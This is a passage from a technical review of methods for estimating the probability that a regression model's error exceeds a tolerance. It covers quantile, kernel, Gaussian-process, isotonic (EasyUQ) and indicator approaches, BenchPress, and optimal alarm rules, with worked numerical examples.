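The method gives only a wide range for p when the tolerance lies beyond the outermost estimated percentile. At input A, the 10th and 90th percentiles are −1.28 and 1.28. An analyst who has estimated only the nine percentiles from the 10th to the 90th knows only that at most 10 percent of residuals lie below −2 and at most 10 percent lie above 2, so p is between 0 and 20 percent. A narrower range requires more extreme percentiles or an assumption about the tails.

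Estimates of extreme percentiles depend on very few cases. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) estimates all 99 percentiles separately for each hour of the day, using the most recent 364 days, so fewer than four of the 364 prices for each hour should lie above the 99th percentile.

Separately fitted percentiles can also cross, with the 70th below the 60th at some inputs, which would imply a negative probability between them. Sorting them removes the crossing. Simultaneous quantile regression, which Altieri and colleagues used, trains a single network for all quantile levels.

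### Neighbors, kernels and forests

A more literal approach is to find held-out cases similar to x and count their misses. In general form, each held-out case gets a weight wᵢ(x), the weights add up to 1, and

p̂(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · 1{Dᵢ > ε}

where the last factor is the exceedance indicator. With k nearest neighbors, the k closest cases get weight 1/k and the rest get zero.

Suppose the ten held-out cases nearest to x have absolute residuals of

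0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4

Three of the ten neighbors have errors above ε = 2, so p̂(x) = 30 percent. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 14 percentage points, so these ten cases can't distinguish a risk of 15 percent from one of 45 percent. The same neighbors give 60 percent at ε = 1 and zero at ε = 4. The zero doesn't rule out errors that large, because even if their true probability were 26 percent, ten independent cases would contain none about 5 percent of the time.

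The estimate assumes that the error distribution at x is close to that of the neighbors. Using 40 neighbors instead of 10 halves the standard error, but the additional neighbors are farther from x. If 20 of the 40 have a 30 percent risk of exceeding the tolerance and the other 20 have a 5 percent risk, the estimate will center on 17.5 percent, however small its standard error.

Kernel weights fall off gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero after the kth neighbor. The standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p) Σwᵢ²), so uneven weights make the estimate noisier. If the nearest of ten cases has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the ten together carry about as much information as 3.6 equally weighted cases. Zaoui describes the same weighting for squared residuals, which estimates the variance σ̂²(x) rather than the whole distribution.

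Both methods also need a definition of distance. An irrelevant measurement counts as much as a relevant one unless someone removes it or gives it less weight. A random forest, as in Lu and Hardin's method, learns its own definition from the data through its final branches, or leaves. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a prediction model for tabular data, includes a forest of this kind among its baselines. The forest needs only one training run, with squared error as the objective, and every percentile then comes from the cases in its leaves.

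The objective determines which cases the forest treats as similar. Squared-error splits separate groups with different averages. If the forest is trained on signed residuals, separating A from C does not reduce the squared error, since both average zero. A forest trained on absolute residuals will separate A from C but will hardly separate B from C, whose averages are 1.56 and 1.60. It would then estimate about a 2.6 percent chance of exceeding ε = 4 for both B and C, when the true chances are 0.6 percent for B and 4.6 percent for C.

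### Gaussian processes on the residuals

A Gaussian process treats the regressor's bias as an unknown smooth function of x. The starting assumption is that the bias at any input is Gaussian with mean zero, and that a chosen kernel function k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the biases at two inputs. Nearby inputs have similar biases. Given the held-out residuals r and a noise variance s², the updated mean and variance of the bias at x are

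m(x) = kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹r

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹kₓ

Here K contains the kernel values between pairs of held-out cases, and kₓ contains those between x and each held-out case. The folded-normal formula again gives the exceedance probability, with mean m(x) and variance v(x) + s².

Suppose ten held-out cases are practically identical to B, their residuals average 1.5, and both the noise variance and the starting variance of the bias are 1. The updated bias has mean 1.36 and variance 0.09, which gives p = 27.2 percent. The mean is below 1.5 because the starting assumption pulls it towards zero. More cases with the same average residual would move the estimate towards 30.9 percent. Far from any held-out case, the mean returns to zero and the variance grows to reflect the lack of data.

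The standard version assumes the same noise at every input. With equal numbers of A, B and C, it would learn all three biases but use the average noise variance, 2, for each. It would then put the probability of exceeding the tolerance at 15.7 percent for both A and C, which is more than three times the true value at A and half the true value at C. Exact calculation also becomes slow with many held-out cases, because the computation grows with the cube of their number.

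Altieri and colleagues tested a Gaussian-process method called RIO as one of their models of the error. For absolute error, it was not the best baseline at any tolerance on any of their eight datasets.

### Conditioning on the prediction

Similar cases are often hard to find because x contains many measurements. One solution is to replace x with a single number, the prediction f(x). *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2023) does this with isotonic distributional regression. The method needs only past pairs of predictions and outcomes, so it works even when the regressor's inputs are secret or very large.

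The assumption is isotonicity, meaning that for every threshold t, the probability that Y exceeds t never falls as the prediction rises. For each t, the method sorts the held-out cases by prediction and marks each with 1 if its outcome is at most t and 0 otherwise. It then finds the non-increasing sequence closest to these marks in squared error. If the marks are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The result is 1, 1, ½, ½, 0, 0. Written as a formula, with the cases in order of prediction, the estimate for case j is

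F̂(t | f(xⱼ)) = min over k ≤ j of max over l ≥ j of the average mark from case k to case l

Repeating this for every t gives a distribution of Y at each prediction, with linear interpolation between predictions. The exceedance probability is

p̂ = F̂(f(x) − ε | f(x)) + 1 − F̂(f(x) + ε | f(x))

EasyUQ has nothing to tune, and Walz and colleagues cite a proof that no other isotonic estimate has a lower CRPS on the data used for fitting. The method also corrects any bias that depends only on the prediction. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* with four forecasts that are increasing transformations of one another. Their root mean squared errors range from 7.58 to 12.46, but EasyUQ produces the same distributions of Y for all four, with a CRPS of 3.52. The exceedance probabilities still differ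 because each forecast f(x) falls at a different point in that distribution.

The estimate is the same for all inputs with the same prediction. If the regressor returns 10 at A, B and C, and the three are equally common, the estimate is 22.4 percent at each, which is also the estimate from pooled residuals. This is the right probability for someone who sees only the prediction, but it is not p(x).

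Isotonicity also fails when the noise varies. Suppose outcomes have mean 10 and standard deviation 1 when the prediction is 10, and mean 11 and standard deviation 3 when it is 11. An outcome below 7 is then more likely at the higher prediction (9.1 percent) than at the lower one (0.1 percent). If these are the only two predictions and they are equally common, the method replaces both probabilities with their average, 4.6 percent. At the prediction of 10, this raises the estimated probability of an error larger than ε = 3 from 0.3 to 4.8 percent. Walz and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussians with unequal spreads always violate the assumption, but argue that spreads usually vary only mildly and that the violations then occur only in the far tails.

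A poor regressor can also violate the assumption that outcomes rise with predictions, as *EnScale* (2025), a study of methods for adding local detail to climate simulations, points out. EasyUQ still returns distributions in that case, but they are no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, found a subtler flaw in the method's probability integral transform (PIT) values, the percentiles at which new outcomes fall in their predicted distributions. These should spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in global wind forecasts and in a simulation with 2 million test cases, they piled up at simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. The averaging step causes these spikes. Within a pool of four cases, F̂ can only be a multiple of one quarter, and pools of many different sizes produce the same simple fractions.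 The spikes probably went unnoticed in earlier studies because the histograms used only 10 to 20 bins.

The estimate of p(x) therefore jumps as the tolerance changes. Smoothing each step with a Gaussian kernel removed the spikes and left the CRPS almost unchanged (from 0.4397 to 0.4395 for wind), but it made the percentiles uneven in other ways. Biegert and colleagues say that smoothing without losing calibration is an open problem.

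Weather researchers have used EasyUQ to add uncertainty estimates to AI models that return a single forecast. In *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024) applied two methods to Pangu-Weather: EasyUQ and a neural network that can use additional weather variables. They fitted both methods on data from 2018 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2022. With methods of this kind, Pangu-Weather's forecasts over Europe were better than those of a leading physics-based system for up to five days ahead.

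Gneiting and colleagues and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead fit EasyUQ to the same period they evaluate. This treats competing weather models equally, but the scores slightly overstate how well EasyUQ would do on new forecasts.

### Comparisons on real data

Two studies compare EasyUQ with a form of conformal prediction that behaves much like pooled residuals. The conformal method fits a straight line from forecast to outcome and adds the past residuals to the line, so all its distributions have essentially the same shape. The first two columns of results come from Walz and colleagues, and the last comes from Bandy and colleagues. For a point forecast, the CRPS is the mean absolute error.

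| Mean CRPS | Global temperature, 3 days ahead (K) | Frankfurt rainfall, 1 day ahead (mm) | Denver temperature, 1 hour ahead (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 0.998 | 1.125 | 1.1536 |
| Conformal, fixed shape | 0.731 | 0.886 | 0.8329 |
| EasyUQ | 0.736 | 0.732 | 0.8305 |
| Two-piece Gaussian | | | 0.8324 |
| Asymmetric Laplace | | | 0.8312 |

The choice of estimator hardly matters for temperature. Walz and colleagues explain that Gaussian errors with constant variance describe temperature well, so a fixed shape loses little. In Denver, the two ACCRUE models also used the previous hour's dew point, wind speed and air pressure. Training used a year of hourly data, and testing used about six months. All four methods still came within 0.3 percent of one another. Either those measurements carry little information about the size of the errors, or the models did not learn to use it.

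Rainfall, by contrast, is often exactly zero and never negative, and heavy rain is harder to predict than drizzle. The fixed shape assigned probability to negative rainfall. Moving that probability to zero improved its CRPS only to 0.850, still much worse than EasyUQ's.

The best estimator depends on the dataset and sometimes on the tolerance. Altieri and colleagues tested baselines for detecting large absolute errors on eight datasets. A conditional Gaussian for Y was the best baseline at every tolerance on three datasets, and quantile regression for Y was the best at every tolerance on one. On the other four, the best baseline changed with the tolerance.

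Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*. They tested Gaussians, mixtures, quantile trees and other estimators on 39 datasets, with 50 to 20,000 training cases. They also tested tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many artificial datasets. Given labeled cases and a new input, such a network returns a distribution for Y without further training. TabPFN outputs a probability for each of many narrow bins, so p(x) is the total probability of the bins outside f(x) ± ε. A user could supply held-out residuals as the labels instead, but Izbicki and Rodrigues tested only the original outcomes.

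A foundation model had the lowest loss for estimating the probability density on 32 of the 39 datasets with 50 training cases and on 36 with 1,000. With 20,000, a foundation model was best on 12 of the 16 datasets that were large enough. In a separate test on the distances of galaxies, TabPFN with 50,000 training cases beat every conventional method with 500,000. Learning well from few cases matters for error models, which often have only a few hundred or a few thousand held-out cases to learn from.

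The exceptions mostly involved outcomes with a special structure. On one dataset with a long right tail, a simple log-normal formula did better with 50 training cases, but its advantage disappeared with more data. On retail purchases, where outcomes cluster around certain values, a network that sorts outcomes into bins and was trained only on that dataset stayed ahead even at 20,000 cases.

Calibration, which Izbicki and Rodrigues measured by how far the PIT values departed from an even spread, followed a different pattern. The TabPFN models were among the best calibrated with 50 training cases but only average with 5,000 or more. At those larger sizes, mixture density networks, which output a Gaussian mixture for each input, were typically best. An accurate density can still give exceedance probabilities that are systematically somewhat too high or too low.

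Newer foundation models have extended the lead in accuracy. *TabPFN-3* reports a lower pinball loss, averaged over percentiles from 10 to 90, than a linear quantile model, boosted trees, a quantile forest and another foundation model. Those percentiles leave out the tails, which determine most exceedance probabilities at loose tolerances. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the successor model had the best average CRPS rank among 53 methods on 101 datasets. It beat TabPFN-3 on 85 of them, though the median improvement was only 1.3 percent.

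The ranking changes again when models are compared on coverage. *TabReliBench* (2026) compared 12 models that output distributions, on 81 datasets, by how much the coverage of their 80 percent intervals differed from 80 percent. TabPFN-3.5 had an average rank of 4.52 on the combined coverage error, behind Causilo at 3.43 and TabICLv2 at 3.99. BART, an older method based on sums of decision trees, had an average rank of 7.41.

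## Is it better to model one tolerance, the average error or the whole distribution?

A model of the whole error distribution gives p(x) for every tolerance, but a user with one fixed tolerance may not need the others. An error model can instead learn the yes-or-no exceedance indicator directly, or learn the average size of the error, which the developer then converts to a probability. The best choice depends mostly on how rare exceedances are and how well the developer knows the shape of the error distribution.

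### Learning the exceedance indicator

The developer fixes ε and trains a classifier on the exceedance indicators, I, of the held-out cases to output a probability q(x). Two losses are standard:

log loss: −log q(x) if I = 1, and −log(1 − q(x)) if I = 0

Brier loss: (I − q(x))²

The Brier loss and the log loss both have their lowest expected value when the estimate q(x) equals the true probability p(x). For the Brier loss, the expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and only the first term depends on q. The losses differ in how they penalize mistakes about rare events. If p is 5 percent, the Brier loss penalizes estimates of 0.5 and 9.5 percent equally, since both are off by 4.5 points. The expected log loss rises about five times as much for the estimate of 0.5 percent as for 9.5 percent. This heavier penalty is useful when understating a risk is the worse mistake, but it also gives a single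 mislabeled case a lot of influence when q is close to zero.

An indicator model needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and its target can be simpler than the full distribution. In the running example, inputs B and C are almost equally risky at ε = 2. An indicator model can give them the same output and only has to separate them from A, whereas a distribution model also has to learn that B is biased and C is noisy. But the indicator model's output then doesn't show that C is much riskier than B at ε = 4.

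*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check prediction intervals. Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to make intervals wide enough to cover a chosen share of cases, such as 90 percent, on average over inputs. Coverage at particular inputs can be much lower, so the paper estimates the probability that the interval contains y, given x. For the interval f(x) ± ε, this probability is 1 − p(x).

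Zhou and colleagues build the intervals on half of the data and label each case in the other half by whether its interval contains y. They then train a classifier on these labels and adjust its outputs to match observed frequencies. They average the results over five random splits. Their convergence theorem bounds the largest error at any input by the sum of the classifier's own error and the change in coverage when they retrain the predictor on all the data. With a fixed regressor and a fixed ε, only the classifier's error remains. The theorem assumes that this error shrinks as data accumulate, so it doesn't tell a developer how many cases are enough. Based on simulations, they suggest a minimum of roughly 800.

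On nine real datasets, the average gap between the classifier's stated coverage and the observed coverage was typically below 0.01. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervals were designed to cover 90 percent of cases, and a classifier that output 90 percent for every input would also have a small gap. The bicycle-rental example is more informative. There, constant-width intervals covered close to the intended share of cases overall but too few during peak commuting hours, and the classifier's estimates broadly followed that pattern.

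They also ran a simulation with 200 input variables in which only one of them affected the noise. With 500 labeled cases, the estimated coverage closely tracked the true coverage. However, the estimate was a smooth curve in that one variable, so the method did not have to find it among the 200. In another simulation, logistic regression failed because the true coverage pattern was nonlinear. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that for an arbitrary interval method, learning the coverage can be as hard as learning the whole distribution of y given x.

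### What counting exceedances costs

An indicator model treats a residual just above the tolerance the same as one ten times larger. A simple case shows how much information this loses. Take m similar held-out cases whose residuals are Gaussian with mean zero and unknown standard deviation σ, and write t = ε/σ. The share of exceedances has variance

p(1 − p)/m

The alternative is to estimate σ² by the average squared residual and calculate p = 2Φ(−ε/σ). The estimate of σ² has variance 2σ⁴/m, so the estimate of σ has variance of about σ²/(2m). A small change in σ changes p at the rate 2tφ(t)/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The variance of the estimated p is therefore approximately

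(2tφ(t)/σ)² × σ²/(2m) = 2t²φ(t)²/m

Dividing the first variance by the second shows how many times as many cases counting needs for the same precision:

p(1 − p) / (2t²φ(t)²)

If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, we can estimate the probability of exceeding a tolerance either by counting exceedances or by fitting σ. With n cases and a tolerance of 2σ, the variance of the estimate is about 0.0434/n for counting and 0.0233/n for the fitted Gaussian, a ratio of about 1.9. At 3σ the ratio is about 7.6. With 1,000 cases, we expect only 2.7 errors beyond 3σ, and the standard error of the counted fraction is 61 percent of the true probability. For the fitted Gaussian it is 22 percent, because all 1,000 residuals help to estimate σ.

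This advantage depends on the errors being Gaussian. The last column of the table gives the true probabilities if the errors instead follow a heavier-tailed distribution, a Student t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation.

| Tolerance | p if errors are Gaussian | Data needed for counting, relative to a fitted Gaussian | p if errors follow the Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
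| 1σ | 31.7% | 1.9 times | 25.3% |
| 2σ | 4.6% | 1.9 times | 4.9% |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 7.6 times | 1.2% |
| 4σ | 0.006% | 110 times | 0.36% |

With Student t errors, a fitted Gaussian converges to a 0.27 percent probability of an error beyond 3σ, when the true probability is more than four times as high. More data does not reduce this bias of 0.90 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the observed fraction of errors beyond 3σ has a standard error of 0.34 points. The Gaussian estimate is closer on average only when there are fewer than about 150 cases.

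At 2σ the bias is small, but the Gaussian model loses its advantage in precision. Occasional huge residuals give its estimate of σ² four times the variance it has for Gaussian errors, so the resulting estimate of p has about twice the variance of a simple count.

Fitting a Student t would recover much of the lost precision, because the gain comes from assuming the right shape. But evidence about the tail's shape comes mostly from the same rare, large errors that an indicator model counts. A developer with few such errors has to rely on an assumption, whichever target the model learns.

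### Agreement across tolerances

When a separate classifier is trained for each tolerance, the estimated probability of exceeding ε may rise as ε grows, which never happens with a model of the full distribution. Suppose the true probabilities at an input are 10 percent for ε = 2 and 8 percent for ε = 2.2, and each classifier's estimate has an independent standard error of 3 points. The two estimates will be in the wrong order 32 percent of the time. Such reversals are rarer when the classifiers are trained on the same cases, because they tend to make similar mistakes.

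Sorting the estimates at each input ensures that the probability of exceeding a tolerance never rises as the tolerance increases, and it cannot increase the estimates' total squared error. Another solution is to train a second classifier only on the cases that exceeded the smaller tolerance. If 30 percent of errors exceed 2, and a fifth of those exceed 4, the probability of exceeding 4 is 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percent. This product can never be larger than the probability of exceeding the smaller tolerance, but the second classifier has fewer cases to train on.

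An indicator model trained on many tolerances at once comes close to a distribution model. Adding up the Brier loss over all tolerances gives the CRPS for D, which weights every tolerance equally, including those the user doesn't care about. A developer who knows that ε will be between 2 and 4 can add up the Brier loss over only that range.

### Predicting the average error

Vasilyev and colleagues define a predictor's conditional risk as its expected loss given the input:

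g(x) = E[loss | X = x]

We can't observe g(x) directly, but each held-out loss is a noisy, unbiased measurement of it. We can therefore estimate g by ordinary regression, with the held-out losses as labels. If the loss is the exceedance indicator, g(x) is p(x), so an indicator model is a special case.

Their first bound concerns how much worse the trained error model is than the best one in its class, measured by the average absolute distance from g(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

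2R̂ + 2M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where R̂ measures how easily the class of models can fit random noise, M is the largest possible loss, and n is the number of held-out cases. For an exceedance indicator, M = 1. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points, which is more than the whole exceedance probability at input A.

The bound also doesn't hold as stated when losses are noisy. It measures the distance from g(x), but training can only use the observed losses, and minimizing the absolute distance from those gives their median rather than their mean. Suppose the error has a 30 percent chance of exceeding the tolerance at every input, and the error model can only output a constant. Most observed losses are 0, so the constant that minimizes the average absolute error tends to 0 as data accumulate. That estimate is 30 percentage points too low, even though the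 bound shrinks towards zero. Minimizing squared error avoids this because it gives the mean, and Vasilyev and colleagues trained the models in their regression experiments this way.

Those experiments covered eight datasets with 506 to 5,875 cases. Half of each dataset trained the regressor, 40 percent trained the error model, and 10 percent was for testing. Random forests were usually the best error models. For a linear regressor on the energy dataset, the predicted squared errors were off by 2.41 on average with a forest and 7.87 with a linear error model. On this dataset, using a better error model to choose which predictions to pass to a human generally led to lower costs.

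On the housing dataset, a random-forest regressor had an average squared error of 14.56. The four error models' predictions of the squared error were off by 17.3 to 20.4 on average, while predicting zero for every house would have been off by only 14.56. This doesn't make the error models useless, because they were trained to predict the mean, and average absolute error rewards predictions near the median.

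For classification, Vasilyev and colleagues instead estimate the probability of each class and calculate the expected loss from those probabilities. They prove that the resulting error is at most M times the total absolute error in the class probabilities, averaged over inputs. For a small image classifier with an average loss of 1.30, their best probability model predicted the loss with an average error of 0.28, compared with 1.09 for their best model that predicted the loss directly. However, the best probability model was a large network pretrained on another image collection. When both approaches used the same small network, the average errors were much closer, at 0.96 and 1.09. The closest equivalent for a regressor is to estimate the distribution of Y and calculate the expected loss from it.

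Turning an average error into an exceedance probability takes one more step. If errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the mean absolute error is about 0.80σ, so a predicted mean μ(x) implies

p(x) = 2Φ(−0.80ε/μ(x))

Estimating σ this way needs only 14 percent more data than using squared residuals. At input B, the formula is accurate for ε = 2, giving 30.6 percent when the true probability is 30.9 percent. For ε = 4 it overestimates, giving 4.1 percent instead of 0.6 percent, because B's errors come mostly from bias and their distribution is narrower than the formula assumes.

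Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, combine an average-error model with a softened form of the indicator. Their network predicts a turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions and a confidence value, which is trained to match exp(−e/τ), where e is the absolute error and τ = 5. This target falls smoothly as the error grows, from 0.82 at an error of 1 to 0.37 at 5 and 0.14 at 10. Its expected value is the probability that the error is smaller than a tolerance drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean τ, so it averages over many tolerances and is not the probability that the error stays within 5.

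A second model then predicts the absolute error from this confidence value, two measures of uncertainty and the input's distance from the training data. The researchers convert its output to a trust score from 0 to 100, which is not a probability. Ranking predictions by confidence separated better from worse ones, with a mean absolute error of 0.202 overall and 0.070 for the most confident tenth. All the labels came from one turbine, although the scores are meant for 56 others.

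### How BenchPress gets from errors to probabilities

BenchPress also starts from predicted errors, but converts them to probabilities by counting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3 percent of the table. BenchPress predicts a missing score from the averages for that model and that benchmark. It then adds a correction based on two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, all learned from the known scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the errors by repeatedly hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest.

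The error model uses two kinds of information that are available before anyone runs the benchmark:

- **Disagreement between predictors.** BenchPress makes the same prediction with slightly different settings and with 12 other methods, then measures how far the results spread.
- **Support in the table.** This includes how many scores are known for the model and for the benchmark, how widely the benchmark's scores vary, and how closely the most similar model and benchmark track the ones in question.

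A small neural network learns to predict log(1 + error) from these features. The logarithm keeps a few very large errors from dominating the fit, but it means the output is not the expected error. For example, if errors of 1 and 15 points are equally likely, their average is 8, but converting the average logarithm back gives 4.7. This difference doesn't matter here because the next step uses only the order of the risk scores.

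In that step, BenchPress calculates for each risk bin the share of predictions whose error is within the tolerance. It then adjusts these shares so that trust never rises with risk, and interpolates between bins to get the trust probability for a new prediction.

Dividing the work this way makes good use of limited data. The network learns from the size of every error, and counting is needed only along a single risk score, so each bin can hold many cases. The method assumes no particular shape for the error distribution and works for any tolerance without retraining the network. Its weakness, as with any single score, is that two predictions like B and C would land in the same bin and get the same probability at ε = 4.

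Among the 20 percent of predictions with the lowest risk scores, the median error was 1.83 points, compared with 4.63 for all predictions. It was 2.51 for the lowest 40 percent and 3.10 for the lowest 60 percent. These figures come from about 20,000 test predictions but only 2,604 distinct scores, so the effective sample is much smaller.

The prediction intervals suggest that counting was a sensible choice. BenchPress builds each interval by dividing the held-out errors by their risk scores, taking a high percentile of the results, and multiplying it by the new prediction's risk score. The 80 and 95 percent intervals were 19.6 and 35.4 points wide, a ratio of 1.81. Gaussian errors would give 1.53. A Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom gives 1.81, and its tails are even heavier than those in the table above. A Gaussian fitted to these scaled errors would therefore probably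 understate the chance of large misses.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that the 80 percent intervals narrowed from 32.3 to 23.0 points when the number of known scores for a benchmark rose from 5 to 20, while coverage stayed close to 80 percent. They evaluated the risk score mainly on ranking, which does not establish that a trust probability of, for example, 70 percent is accurate.

### When can another model improve on the estimate?

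An indicator model's probabilities already imply an estimate of its loss. If it outputs q, and exceedances occur with probability q, its expected Brier loss is q(1 − q). Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) show in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a separately trained model can improve on this estimate only if the probabilities are wrong in a way that the second model can detect.

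Suppose an indicator model predicts a 30 percent chance of exceedance for every input, but the inputs belong to two equally common groups with true exceedance probabilities of 10 and 50 percent. The model is right on average, and its prediction implies an expected Brier loss of 0.21 for every input. The actual average losses are 0.13 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. A loss model that learns these values is more accurate than the constant estimate of 0.21, and its corrections to that estimate show that the predicted probability is too high in the first group and too low in the second.

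This works because of an identity for the Brier loss:

(I − q)² − q(1 − q) = (I − q)(1 − 2q)

The left side of the identity is the gap between the actual loss and the model's own estimate of it. A loss model can improve on that estimate only if its corrections are correlated with this gap. The identity implies that the same corrections, multiplied by 1 − 2q, are then correlated with I − q, the error in the stated probability. Such a correlation violates multicalibration, which requires stated probabilities to be right on average for each group in a collection of groups of inputs or, more generally, for each weighting in a collection of weightings.

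By the theorem, if a loss model reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimate by α, there is a multicalibration failure of size at least α/2. Conversely, if there is a failure of size β, of the kind that involves the factor 1 − 2q, some loss model reduces that error by at least β². A failure of 0.1 therefore guarantees a reduction of only 0.01, which may be hard to detect in a small sample.

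The factor 1 − 2q also creates a blind spot at q = 0.5. The Brier loss there is 0.25 whether or not the error exceeds the tolerance, so no loss model can improve on predicting 0.25, even if the true probability is 5 percent. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with blind spots at different probabilities.

The theorem covers yes-or-no labels and bounded proper losses, such as the Brier loss, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. An appendix extends it to other losses, provided that no fixed relabeling of the predictor's outputs would lower its loss. Both versions require binary labels, so the theorem applies to an indicator model and to a distribution model's exceedance probability at any one tolerance, but not to the size of a regressor's error.

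In experiments on credit-default and bank-marketing data, loss models had a larger advantage when the original predictor was worse calibrated in its worst subgroup. The advantage was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were already well calibrated. If a second model does predict an indicator model's loss better, the useful response for a developer is to correct the indicator model's probabilities. New information can make this possible even when the indicator model already uses its inputs well. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but also has the patient's medical history.

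## How well do these scores single out the bad predictions?

Someone who can recheck only a few predictions needs a score that ranks the riskiest inputs first, but the score doesn't have to be an exact probability. How well any score can do this depends on both the regressor's errors and the error model.

### The best possible alarm

An alarm rule flags some inputs. Its detection rate is the share of bad predictions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good predictions it flags. The optimal rule flags x when p(x) > γ. Lowering γ raises both rates.

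Altieri and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests. By the lemma, the best way to choose between two hypotheses is to compare how likely the evidence is under each. Here the hypotheses are that the prediction is good and that it is bad, and the evidence is x. If π is the regressor's overall miss rate, Bayes' rule gives

(density of x among bad predictions) / (density of x among good predictions) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × [(1 − π) / π]

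The miss rate π doesn't depend on x, and the right-hand side rises with p(x). Setting a cutoff for the ratio is therefore the same as setting an alarm threshold γ for p(x).

The running example shows why no other rule does better. At ε = 2, flagging 100 cases like C catches about 32 bad predictions and causes 68 false alarms. Flagging 100 cases like A catches about 5 and causes 95. If a rule flags cases like A but not cases like C, replacing some of the A cases with enough C cases to keep the number of false alarms the same would catch more bad predictions. If p(x) were the same everywhere, no such swap would help, and no rule would do better than flagging at random.

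*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends the argument to predictions of unequal value. Suppose accepting the prediction at x brings a reward r(x) and an expected loss l(x), and the user limits the total expected loss. The best rule then accepts the inputs with the lowest l(x)/r(x), so a prediction with twice the reward can have twice the expected loss and still rank the same.

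Even the optimal rule can perform poorly. Suppose A, B and C are equally common and we know the true p(x). On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the rule's AUROC at ε = 2 is only 67, and catching 90 percent of the bad predictions means flagging 57 percent of the good ones. No score computed from x can do better, because whether a prediction at B or C misses depends on noise that can't be predicted from x. At ε = 4, where C accounts for 88 percent of the misses, the AUROC rises to 80. An AUROC of 70 on real data may therefore come from a poor score, or from a good score for errors that are hard to predict.

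### Diversity detectors

In practice, users have only an estimate of p(x). Using this estimate directly as the risk score gives what statisticians call a plug-in score, and its ranking suffers wherever the estimated error distribution is wrong. Altieri and colleagues (2024) proposed "diversity" detectors to compensate. These use the same estimated distribution but learn from examples how to turn it into a score:

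1. Fit an error model that estimates the distribution of D at each input, either directly or through the distribution of Y.
2. Divide the training cases into good ones, with D ≤ ε, and bad ones, with D > ε.
3. At each input, draw many independent pairs of errors (u, v) from the estimated distribution.
4. Score each pair with a function h(u, v) that lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the order of the pair. The average over pairs is the input's score, H(x).
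5. Adjust h to make H(x) low on the good cases and high on the bad ones.

In the experiments h was a small neural network with two inputs, and training minimized

L = ½ × (average H over good cases) − ½ × (average H over bad cases)

The name comes from C. R. Rao's diversity coefficient, the expected difference between two random members of a population. With h(u, v) = (u − v)², for example, H is twice the variance. That choice would be poor at flagging bad predictions, because an input where the regressor is always wrong by the same large amount would score zero.

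A better choice is to set h = 1 when both errors exceed ε, and h = 0 otherwise. Because the two draws are independent,

H(x) = P(D₁ > ε | x) × P(D₂ > ε | x) = p(x)²

At ε = 2 this gives 0.2 percent for A, 9.5 percent for B and 10.1 percent for C. Squaring doesn't change the order of non-negative numbers, so this score ranks inputs as p(x) does, and an alarm threshold of γ² on H flags the same inputs as γ on p. With an estimated distribution, the same h reproduces the plug-in ranking, so a learned h can do better only by ranking inputs differently.

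Suppose an error model makes every error half its real size. At ε = 1, it estimates a probability of 30.9 percent for B and 31.7 percent for C. The true values are 69.8 and 61.7 percent, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. An h that counts pairs in which both errors exceed 0.5 restores the correct order. It gives B a score of 48.7 percent and C a score of 38.1 percent, which are the squares of the true probabilities.

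Learning that correction requires cases whose good and bad labels reflect errors on new data. Altieri and colleagues took the labels from the regressor's own training set, where errors tend to be smaller than on new data, so their h was unlikely to learn the correction. There is also no h that can separate two inputs if the error model estimates the same distribution for both, because h receives only the drawn errors and not x.

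A learned h can make the ranking slightly worse when the estimated distributions are already right. The training objective L is linear in h, so the h that minimizes it equals 1 for every pair of errors that is more common among bad cases than among good ones, and 0 for every other pair. For A, B and C at ε = 2, with exact distributions, this h equals 1 for a pair in which both errors are 1.9. As a result, it ranks B above C, although C is slightly riskier.

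### Results on eight datasets

Altieri and colleagues tested the detectors on eight datasets from the public UCI repository. They set three tolerances for absolute error and three for relative error, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, holding out a tenth of the cases for testing each time. They paired each of three estimators (a conditional Gaussian, simultaneous quantile regression and the KNIFE mixture) with both targets, Y and D, which gave six plug-in scores and six matching diversity detectors.

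The table shows the results for the middle absolute tolerance on each dataset, with standard deviations over the seeds in brackets.

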